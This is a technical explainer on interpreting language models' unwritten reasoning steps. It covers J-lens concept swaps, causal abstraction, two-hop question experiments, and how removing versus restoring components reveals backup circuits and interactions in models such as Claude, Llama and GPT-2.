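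### Exchanging one concept for another

The J-lens also provides a way to write. To replace a source concept s, such as "spider", with a target concept t, such as "ant", Anthropic's researchers compute

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c).

- h is the original activation.
- V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for the source and the target, v_s and v_t.
- c is a pair of numbers, the strengths of the two directions in h. The researchers compute it as V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives the combination of the two directions that comes closest to h.
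- σ exchanges the two numbers in c.

Suppose activations have only three numbers, the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (4.6, 0.8, 5). Then c is (4, 1), because 4 times the first direction plus 1 times the second gives (4.6, 0.8, 0). A dot product with the "spider" direction would give 4.6 instead of 4, because it also counts the overlap with "ant". The swap turns c into (1, 4), so the patched activation is (3.4, 3.2, 5). The third number stays at 5 because both directions are zero there.

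In a real model, the researchers usually make the swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers, which also replaces other copies of "spider".

The definitions of direct and indirect effects use the value that the mediator takes on a counterfactual prompt, while a swap gives "ant" whatever strength "spider" had. To measure the total indirect effect with the bee prompt, we would put the directions for "spider" and "bee" in V, record their strengths c' in the bee run, and replace h with h + V(c' − c) in the spider run. A swap is more convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it is more likely to create a state that no prompt would produce. Doubling the strength of the swap, as researchers did in some experiments, increases this risk.

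### Where the J-lens falls short

The J-lens has one direction per token, but many words are made of several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears in its readouts only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Anthropic's researchers built an extension, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally continue, and averaged the activations at the point where it would come next. After adjusting for what all the words have in common, they used the result as the word's direction. The template lens can find "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of an intermediate step.

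In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read it, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. They compare J_ℓ with the best linear prediction of a model's later final-layer vectors, y, from its current activation, h. Ordinary regression gives the slope of that prediction as

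W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The averaged Jacobian J_ℓ would equal W* exactly if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. Real activations are not Gaussian, so J_ℓ differs from W*. There is also a second error, because no linear map can fully reproduce the nonlinear layers in between. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

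Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian starting point, because a few of a transformer's activations are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 10 might push the output in almost unrelated ways in different texts, so that ρ_c is only 0.05. Even if ρ_τ is 1, the product of the three is then 0.5. A direction with an average effect of 1 that always pushes the same way scores 1, twice as much. A step whose effect depends on context could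 therefore decide a particular answer and barely show up in the lens. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial prediction tasks, so we don't yet know how often this happens in large models.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. In some of these pairs, the affected position is the same as the starting one or close to it. Others involve a few special positions that influence, or respond to, many others. The readout therefore leans towards what the model is about to say, even though the average includes all later positions. This seems to conflict with the argument by Ostrow and colleagues that averaging favours effects that stay steady over many positions. The difference may arise partly because their formula leaves out the effect on the current position.

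Yan and colleagues also built a lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. Across six kinds of task, this raised the average number of layer-and-position combinations with the intermediate concept in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. On multi-hop questions, the kind of task closest to the spider prompt, the average barely changed, from 16.6 to 16.4. The filter seems useful in general, but these results are no reason to expect it to measure "spider" better.

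In the middle layers that Anthropic's researchers measured, J-space also accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. It can still be important, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions favoured by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much variance. The researchers also represented unstated steps by another method, averaging activations over several prompts that implied the same step and subtracting the average for all the steps. J-space typically explained only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations. If later layers also use the rest, a swap leaves part of the "spider" inference in place, and mediation analysis counts that part as bypass.

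Finally, the same activation can have several decompositions that fit about equally well. One might contain "spider" and "legs", and another "spiders", "insect" and "eight". Patching the second set would move part of the answer, "eight", along with the reasoning step. The limit on k rules out some decompositions but can still leave several, and the researchers call their setting somewhat arbitrary. A list of concepts also doesn't show how the model relates them to one another.

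### Causal abstraction

With causal abstraction, researchers begin by stating those relationships. They write their hypothesis as a small causal model, which for the spider prompt could be:

animal = A(clue)
answer = N(animal, property).

The function A turns the clue "spins webs" into "spider", and N looks up the number of legs. A rival hypothesis has no "animal" variable and gets the answer in a single memorised step, answer = F(clue, property). The network implements the two-step model if changing some part of its activations affects its answer in the same way that changing "animal" affects the model's answer.

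Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their test, called an interchange intervention, needs two prompts. For example, the base prompt might ask for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the source prompt for the number of wings on the animal that makes honey. In the small model, we take "bee" from the source, keep "legs" from the base, and get the answer 6. In the network, we run the source prompt, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the animal, and insert it into the base run.

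The base answer is 8 and the source answer is 4. If the copied part held the source's answer, the network should output 4, and if it held nothing relevant, the output should remain 8. An output of 6 rules out both possibilities, but the part might still hold only the clue "honey", because a memorised link from "honey" and "legs" to 6 would produce the same result. Testing the same part on new clues, such as "lives in a hive", helps to rule this out.

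Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer the small model predicts. Each test is a standard activation patch, written Y(a, M(a')) in mediation analysis. Causal abstraction requires the patched network to give the specific answer the small model predicts, whereas mediation analysis measures how much the patch changes the answer.

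An interchange intervention requires us to know which part of the activation to copy. Single neurons rarely correspond to concepts, and "animal" may be spread over thousands of numbers. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search to learn the right directions. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k, and the search then works as follows:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R. This expresses them in new coordinates and loses no information.
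2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
3. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the model finish.
4. Compare the output with the small model's prediction, and adjust R to make the prediction more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

After the search has used many pairs, the first k coordinates of Rh are the candidate for "animal". The researcher then measures their accuracy on pairs held out of the search. These k numbers can serve as M in the formulas for direct and indirect effects.

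Unlike a probe, which learns directions from which it can read the animal, this search learns directions that change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. These directions are more relevant to mediation, but the search may find a way of making the model answer 6 that the original run never used. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a network with random weights to a chosen causal model. Distributed alignment search is much more restrictive because it allows only rotations, though several different alignments may still fit the same data. A researcher can check whether the search is creating the match by running it on an untrained copy of the network. If the accuracy is high there too, the "animal" variable comes from the search and not from anything the network learned.

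## Experiments that change an unwritten step and watch the answer

Researchers mostly study unwritten steps with two-hop questions, because they know in advance what the missing step should be and how changing it should change the answer. In a 2024 paper, Sohee Yang and colleagues asked whether large language models "latently perform" multi-hop reasoning. The same year, Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from a model's later layers back into its earlier ones while it answered two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this improved the model's answers. The title of the Biran paper, *Hopping Too Late*, refers to the idea that a model may work out the intermediate fact only after the layers that could have used it have run.

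A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, got both single facts right for 1,029 of the two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues gave it, but answered only 609 of those questions correctly. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models answered some multi-hop questions correctly even after researchers had removed the first fact. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model took the intermediate step. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the step itself.

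### Exchanging the spider for an ant

Anthropic's researchers did this with J-lens swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the spider prompt, "spider" appears in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. The researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Random damage to the activations could easily have stopped the model from answering 8, but it is unlikely to have produced 6, the number of legs on an ant.

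They also swapped plans and decisions. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model rhymed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When they swapped "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. "Morning" comes before the rhyme, so the swap changed more than the last word.

In another test, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the choice in both cases. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at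 Google DeepMind, found this example particularly convincing. His review is among the invited comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

In a more systematic test, Anthropic's researchers used 50 two-hop prompts and picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true step. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often, so these rates depend both on how the model reasons and on how well the directions fit the model.

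### What a swap estimates

It would be easy to read the 70% as the share of the answer that passed through the unwritten step, but a swap measures something else. It keeps the clean prompt a and sets the mediator to a value m* that the researchers have constructed. Its effect is

Y(a) − Y(a, m*).

The total indirect effect uses M(a'), the value from a real counterfactual prompt, where a swap uses m*. The effect of a swap is therefore not a natural indirect effect in either sense of the term. It is closer to the controlled effects Pearl described, where an experimenter chooses the mediator's value. A swap gives the total indirect effect only if the later layers respond to m* as they would to the value from a real prompt about ants.

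The success rate also counts only whether the model's first choice changes and ignores how much the scores change. If a model scores "8" 4 points above "6", a swap that cuts the gap to 1 removes three quarters of the model's preference but counts as a failure, because "8" still comes first. A swap that moves the gap from 0.2 to −0.2 counts as a success, although the change is much smaller. A 70% success rate could therefore go with a large or a small average effect.

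An earlier experiment on a different kind of puzzle used values from real prompts. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,". The correct next word is Beijing, the capital of the country that Shanghai is in. The prompt never names a country or explains the rule, so the model has to infer both from the examples.

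The researchers ran a second list that paired places with telephone calling codes and ended with Oshawa, a Canadian city. They recorded the output of a few attention heads at the last token and copied it into the model's run on a list that paired places with capitals and ended with Florence. The model then gave considerable weight to "Ottawa", although the correct answer was Canada's calling code for the first prompt and Rome for the second. We would expect Ottawa if the heads carried "Canada" and the rest of the model supplied "capital".

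One pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. One test copied the pair's output from lists of universities and calling codes into lists of cities and capitals. With this patch, the matching capital ranked in the model's top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. Without it, the capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Comparing the patched run, Y(a, M(a')), with the clean run gives the total indirect effect of those heads for that pair of prompts. A 2-billion-parameter version of the model had a much weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism and was much less accurate on the puzzles.

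### Was the answer hidden inside the step?

Replacing "spider" with "ant" could change the answer even if the model never looked up how many legs an ant has. Spiders and the number 8 often occur together in text, so the J-lens direction for "spider" could overlap with the one for "8". The swap would then remove some "8" and add some "6".

Anthropic's researchers tested whether swapping the intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5 worked only because that swap contained a little of the answer. If so, it should start to work at the same depth as a swap of the answers themselves. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about "17 percent". The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so this almost certainly means 17 points on that scale, or about a sixth of the network, which would be about ten layers in a 60-layer model.

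The gap is good evidence that the swap did not insert the answer directly, at least for a typical prompt. But the gap is a median over successful swaps, so individual prompts could have no gap.

In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda considers a subtler alternative. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out in parallel that the answer involves something French and that it should be a capital city. Adding a general "Frenchness" direction to a "capital city" direction could then give "Paris" without the model ever inferring "France" and looking up its capital. A swap from "France" to "China" would still change the answer, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

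Nanda thinks this account is unlikely. If "France" and "Paris" were both just expressions of Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well, but in the middle layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the intermediate worked much better. Nanda repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. The core claims held up, but on some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the Frenchness account remains possible for those prompts.

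The Oshawa test rules out a copied answer in a different way. The source prompt called for a calling code, so the researchers weren't copying the answer "Ottawa" from it. They could still have copied a general association with Canada, which the model then added to "capital". However, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports that a separate set of heads, deeper in the model, turned the country into the requested capital. This fits a two-step account better than a simple sum, though a model could also do the addition in its deeper layers.

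### Do the steps come in order?

Arguments based on layer depth assume that a model works out the first fact in earlier layers than the second. Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J-6B, using questions that chain together up to four facts. They read activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a placeholder word in a separate prompt and lets the model continue. If the continuation mentions Canada, the activation probably contained information about it.

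Liu and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which each fact became readable, both at the subject of the question (the thing the chain starts from) and at the question's last token. On two-hop questions, the intermediate fact became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the intermediate fact appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate fact at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

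The effect varied between models. In GPT-J, the same averages for four-hop questions were 5.4 for the first intermediate fact and 9.5 for the answer, the ordinary order. Readouts from early layers are noisy, and a continuation can name the right thing by chance, but the inversion in Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious matches.

They suggest that the wording of a long question may be enough for a model to recall likely answers before it has worked through the chain. A fact can be readable early without affecting the answer, so they also replaced individual activations with versions from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the subject. In Llama 3, where the inversion was clearest, replacing early activations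 at the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing activations at the subject. Llama 3 may therefore represent a likely answer early without relying on it much.

The inversion makes depth a poor guide to the order of reasoning on longer questions, at least in small models. It doesn't undermine the 17-point gap in Claude, because it did not occur on two-hop questions.

### Splitting the step and clamping one part

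The swaps so far relied on J-lens directions both to find the step and to change it. For a more independent test, Anthropic's researchers used their other representation of an unstated step, the average over prompts that imply it, in which J-space explains only about 10–15% of the variance. They split each of these into its J-space part and the remainder, and exchanged the parts separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

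| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens directions, as in the earlier swaps | 60% |
| The J-space part only | 61% |
| The remainder only | 28% |
| The remainder, with the step's J-space part clamped | 6% |

The small J-space part changed the answer about as often as the ordinary swap did, and about twice as often as the much larger remainder. But the remainder still changed the answer 28% of the time. Later layers might use the remainder directly, or they might use it to reconstruct the new concept in J-space and compute the answer from there.

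The researchers used the clamp to distinguish these two routes. They exchanged the remainder again, but held the original concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. If later layers were using the remainder directly, the answer should still have changed about 28% of the time. It changed 6% of the time, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through J-space.

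This is the closest that these experiments come to a mediation claim, because the researchers changed one thing while they held a possible mediator at its natural value. To write it as mediation, let the edit to the remainder be the cause, the J-space coordinates J the mediator, and Y equal to 1 when the answer follows the edit and 0 otherwise. The unedited model gives the original answer, so its Y is about zero. Averaged over the prompts, we have

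total effect = Y(edit) − Y(no edit) ≈ 0.28

pure direct effect = Y(edit, J(no edit)) − Y(no edit) ≈ 0.06

total indirect effect = Y(edit) − Y(edit, J(no edit)) ≈ 0.22.

About four fifths of the edit's effect went through J-space by this measure. An ordinary swap can't give this share, because it shows that a direction affects the answer without showing what the effect passes through.

This experiment still measures the effect of an edit made by researchers, though, and we wanted to explain the effect of a prompt. To find out how much of the difference between "spins webs" and "makes honey" goes through J-space, the researchers would have to clamp J-space while changing the prompt. The result also depends on which directions they clamp. They used every token in the concept's J-space part, plus the concept's own name. If the tokens for China included "Beijing", the clamp would help hold the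 original answer in place, and some of the fall from 28% to 6% would not be due to the intermediate step.

The same split gave a starker result when the model only had to name something it had chosen. The researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item for another before the model named it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. When J-space was clamped, swapping the remainder had no effect. Two-hop answers seem to depend somewhat less on J-space than direct reports do.

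### Concepts that a model holds but does not use

A concept can appear in the readout without the model using it. Anthropic's researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and followed each with several kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello".

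When asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text, even though the swap had relabelled the surrounding language as French. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, so someone monitoring only that readout could not have told which answers depended on it.

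The researchers edited only the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words in the passage. The result therefore shows that the model can continue the text without the edited copies of "Spanish", but it may still need an internal representation of the language to do so.

The results were different for line length. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how long the lines are. Almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout during this task. When the researchers swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at every token, the line breaks stayed where they were, so the model was using information that the lens did not show.

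When the researchers asked the model how long the lines in one passage were, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. They also asked for the first letter of the number, so that the model had to use the count without stating it. The model answered F, which is the first letter of any number in the forties, and the swap changed the answer to S. Results were similar across eleven passages. The count affected the model's output through J-space when the model had to report it or reason with it, but not when the model only had to break a line.

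Even within one task, a direction's role can depend on the layer. In another experiment, the researchers used 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers left the first task largely intact, but in the second task the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing the direction for another item of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model therefore needed the early "France" direction to avoid answering "France" in the second task.

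### Removing whatever is in J-space

In a broader experiment, Anthropic's researchers removed the contents of J-space without first choosing which step to look for. They found the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a band of layers, and deleted the activation's component along each. They spared the directions for words already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not just prevent the model from saying its answer. Deletion over the widest band reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from near perfect to near zero.

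The model still scored at or near its normal level on many other tasks, including answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a given text. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think that writing the steps down reduced the need to hold them in J-space, which fits the idea that written and unwritten steps can serve the same function.

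This supports the general claim that Sonnet 4.5 needs J-space to answer two-hop questions, but it is weaker evidence about any particular step. Performance also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions, translation, summaries and sonnets. Many trivia questions need no intermediate fact, so the deletion must remove more than unwritten steps. The deletion also sets every direction to zero at once, which might never happen on a real prompt. If the model then gets the spider question wrong, we can't tell whether the deletion removed "spider", disrupted the model's understanding of the question, or produced activations that its later layers could not handle.

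### Why swaps fail

Three in ten swaps on Sonnet and Opus failed, and a further experiment suggests some reasons. Anthropic's researchers applied the same swap to a concept in a prompt, whatever the question was. If the model uses one representation of a country for every question, swapping "France" for "China" should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four types of question for each.

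Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded (about 40%). Doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, and none of the number-word swaps did. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer, and the expected new answer often appeared further down its list of likely answers. These prompts name the concept outright, so the test is better evidence about whether the model uses one direction for many questions than about unwritten steps.

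Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-lens before the edit. For number words, the researchers offer two explanations, either of which would produce the same failed swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in a J-space-like form along directions that don't match the J-lens directions.

Some failures clearly come from the method. When asked the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the model answered "Russian". Tchaikovsky's name is several tokens long, and swapping along the J-lens directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer. The researchers then used the template lens, which has a single direction for each whole name, and the answer became "German".

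Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found a similar problem in models that take both images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and made a single-token swap from "Canada" to "Australia". The swap changed the model's answer when they asked which country the flag belonged to, but when they asked for the capital, the model still said "Ottawa". They then used 25 directions for each country and copied the components along them from a run on the Australian flag, which changed the model's answer for the capital to "Canberra".

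The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Huang and Wang tried about eight directions for different forms of a country's name, including translations, and changed fewer than half of the capital answers. With five directions chosen to reconstruct the model's activations, they changed nearly all of the answers. They excluded the names of the capitals from these sets of directions, so they weren't writing in the answer directly. A single-token swap can miss most of a step that the model does use, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the step played no part.

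### Enough to change an answer, but seldom needed for it

Successful swaps provide strong evidence for one kind of sufficiency. On many two-hop prompts, changing the representation of the intermediate is enough to change the answer to match the new intermediate. Swaps can't establish necessity, which would mean that the model would not have given its original answer without the step. A swap adds a competing concept as well as removing one, so "ant" might override an answer that the model would have reached even without "spider".

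Huang and Wang tested sufficiency and necessity separately on the same examples. They showed a model a flag, asked for the country's capital, and kept the examples it got right with the flag and wrong with a plain grey image. To test sufficiency, they ran the model on the grey image and restored only the country-related components to their values from the flag run. To test necessity, they ran the model on the flag and replaced those components with their values from the grey run.

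These two tests correspond to the pure and total indirect effects, with the flag as the clean input a and the grey image as the counterfactual a'. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The examples were selected so that Y(a) is always 1 and Y(a') is always 0, so the total effect is 1. The share of answers that restoration recovers is the average of Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), which is the pure indirect effect. The share that removal makes wrong is the average of Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), which is the total indirect effect.

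With 35 directions for each country, restoring the components in Qwen3-VL-8B recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of examples. At most another 15% of examples could have passed the necessity test without passing the sufficiency test, so the necessity rate is between 15% and about 30%. The interaction, which is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, is therefore between −0.70 and −0.55. This means the country components matter much more when the rest of the model has processed only a grey image than when it has processed the flag.

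The test shows that most of the original answers didn't depend on these components, even though the components could produce the answer when the researchers restored them. The model may still usually infer the country before finding the capital, because the removal leaves behind any information about the country that lies outside the chosen directions, and the model may be able to use it.

Huang and Wang repeated the test on nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, using 25 directions per country. In all three families, the necessity rate fell as the models got larger. Sufficiency rose with size in DeepSeek and Gemma but fell in Qwen. If the same trend holds for larger text-only models, a successful swap will become even weaker evidence that the original answer depended on the changed step.

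## When steps back each other up or depend on each other

Huang and Wang could often restore a country's capital by restoring the model's representation of the country, but removing that representation seldom made a correct answer wrong. We would expect this if the model holds the same step in more than one place. Two toy models show why. Each computes "spider" twice, as copies M₁ and M₂, which are both 1 on the spider prompt and 0 on the bee prompt. The output Y is 1 if the model answers 8 and 0 otherwise. The first model needs only one of the copies to answer 8, while the second needs both. We patch only M₁, so M₂ is part of the bypass.

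| | Either copy is enough | Both copies are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run, Y(a') | 0 | 0 |
| Clean run without M₁, Y(a, M₁(a')) | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run with M₁ restored, Y(a', M₁(a)) | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

A researcher who only removes M₁ from the first model will see no change, and may conclude that the model doesn't use "spider", even though its answer depends entirely on it. In the second model, removing either copy changes the answer, so each copy gets credit for the whole effect, and the credits add up to 2 when the total effect is only 1. Restoring instead double-counts the copies in the first model and misses both in the second.

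Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe these cases as OR and AND gates, after the logical operations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the OR case to an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

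In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. The equivalent in a network is a second route that starts to affect the output when someone removes the first. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but not yet exact duplicates like the original Suzy-and-Billy case. More often, several causes each contribute measurably to the result, which makes them easier to find.

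### A circuit with spare parts

The best-known example of preemption comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

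In rough outline, some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), use this to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach a model to develop backups.

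In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as the general explanation. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model recalled facts, such as which sport a player plays. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less.

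Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes overshot, so the model did better without the head.

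Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model scores its vocabulary. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling enlarges what remains. A model can therefore compensate for losing a step without having a second copy of it.

### What makes an interaction large

Self-repair makes the total indirect effect smaller than the pure indirect effect, so it appears as a negative interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the interaction (the total indirect effect minus the pure one) in terms of the four runs:

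interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier results past it, so an interaction is always possible. They also prove a formula for its size:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the mediator's output, and δ_B is how far it moves the output of the bypass. H̄ is a table of second derivatives of Y, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures curvature, or how much the effect of a small push from the mediator changes as the bypass moves. A limit on the interaction follows:

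|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the greatest curvature in that region.

The interaction is zero if the prompt change doesn't move the mediator, if it doesn't move the bypass, or if the later layers simply add their contributions together.

Making the two prompts more similar shrinks the interaction faster than the pure indirect effect. Suppose that Y = 3m + 2b + 0.5mb, where m is the mediator and b is the bypass. If a change of prompt moves m from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 4, the pure indirect effect is 3 × 2 = 6 and the interaction is 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4. If a smaller change moves m only to 1 and b only to 2, the pure indirect effect halves to 3, while the interaction falls to a quarter, or 1.

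Vaidyanathan and colleagues found results consistent with this when they ranked the attention heads of several models by total indirect effect and by pure indirect effect, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

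Agreement was even lower in some larger models. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the three-name version, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task that requires completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. A list of a model's most important heads can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher removed components or restored them.

Very similar prompts can hide a dependence we want to find. Suppose a model answers the spider question by looking up "legs" for "spider", and let Y be 1 only when it answers 8. If the counterfactual prompt asks for the legs of the animal that makes honey, restoring "spider" gives 8 and removing it gives 6, so both indirect effects are 1 and the interaction is 0. If the counterfactual prompt asks for that animal's wings instead, restoring "spider" gives 0, because spiders have no wings, so the pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. The model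 and the step are the same in both tests, but only the second shows that the model must also be looking up legs for "spider" to lead to 8.

Compiled toy models, by contrast, contain too little interaction to be realistic. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what the network computes and can use it to check their methods. Tracr gives every variable in the program its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a mediator and its bypass therefore usually just add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions could pass this benchmark and still fail on a real language model.

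### Heads that look different when removed and restored

The indirect-object circuit is a better test case, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do by knocking them out in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each counterfactual prompt kept the sentence's structure but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Y was the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. These are the averages for five of the heads (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9):

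| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it, so it ranks 12th by total indirect effect. A researcher who removed one head at a time would greatly underestimate L9H9's importance. L9H6 falls from 2nd by pure indirect effect to 142nd by total indirect effect, because restoring it helps the model but removing it also helps.

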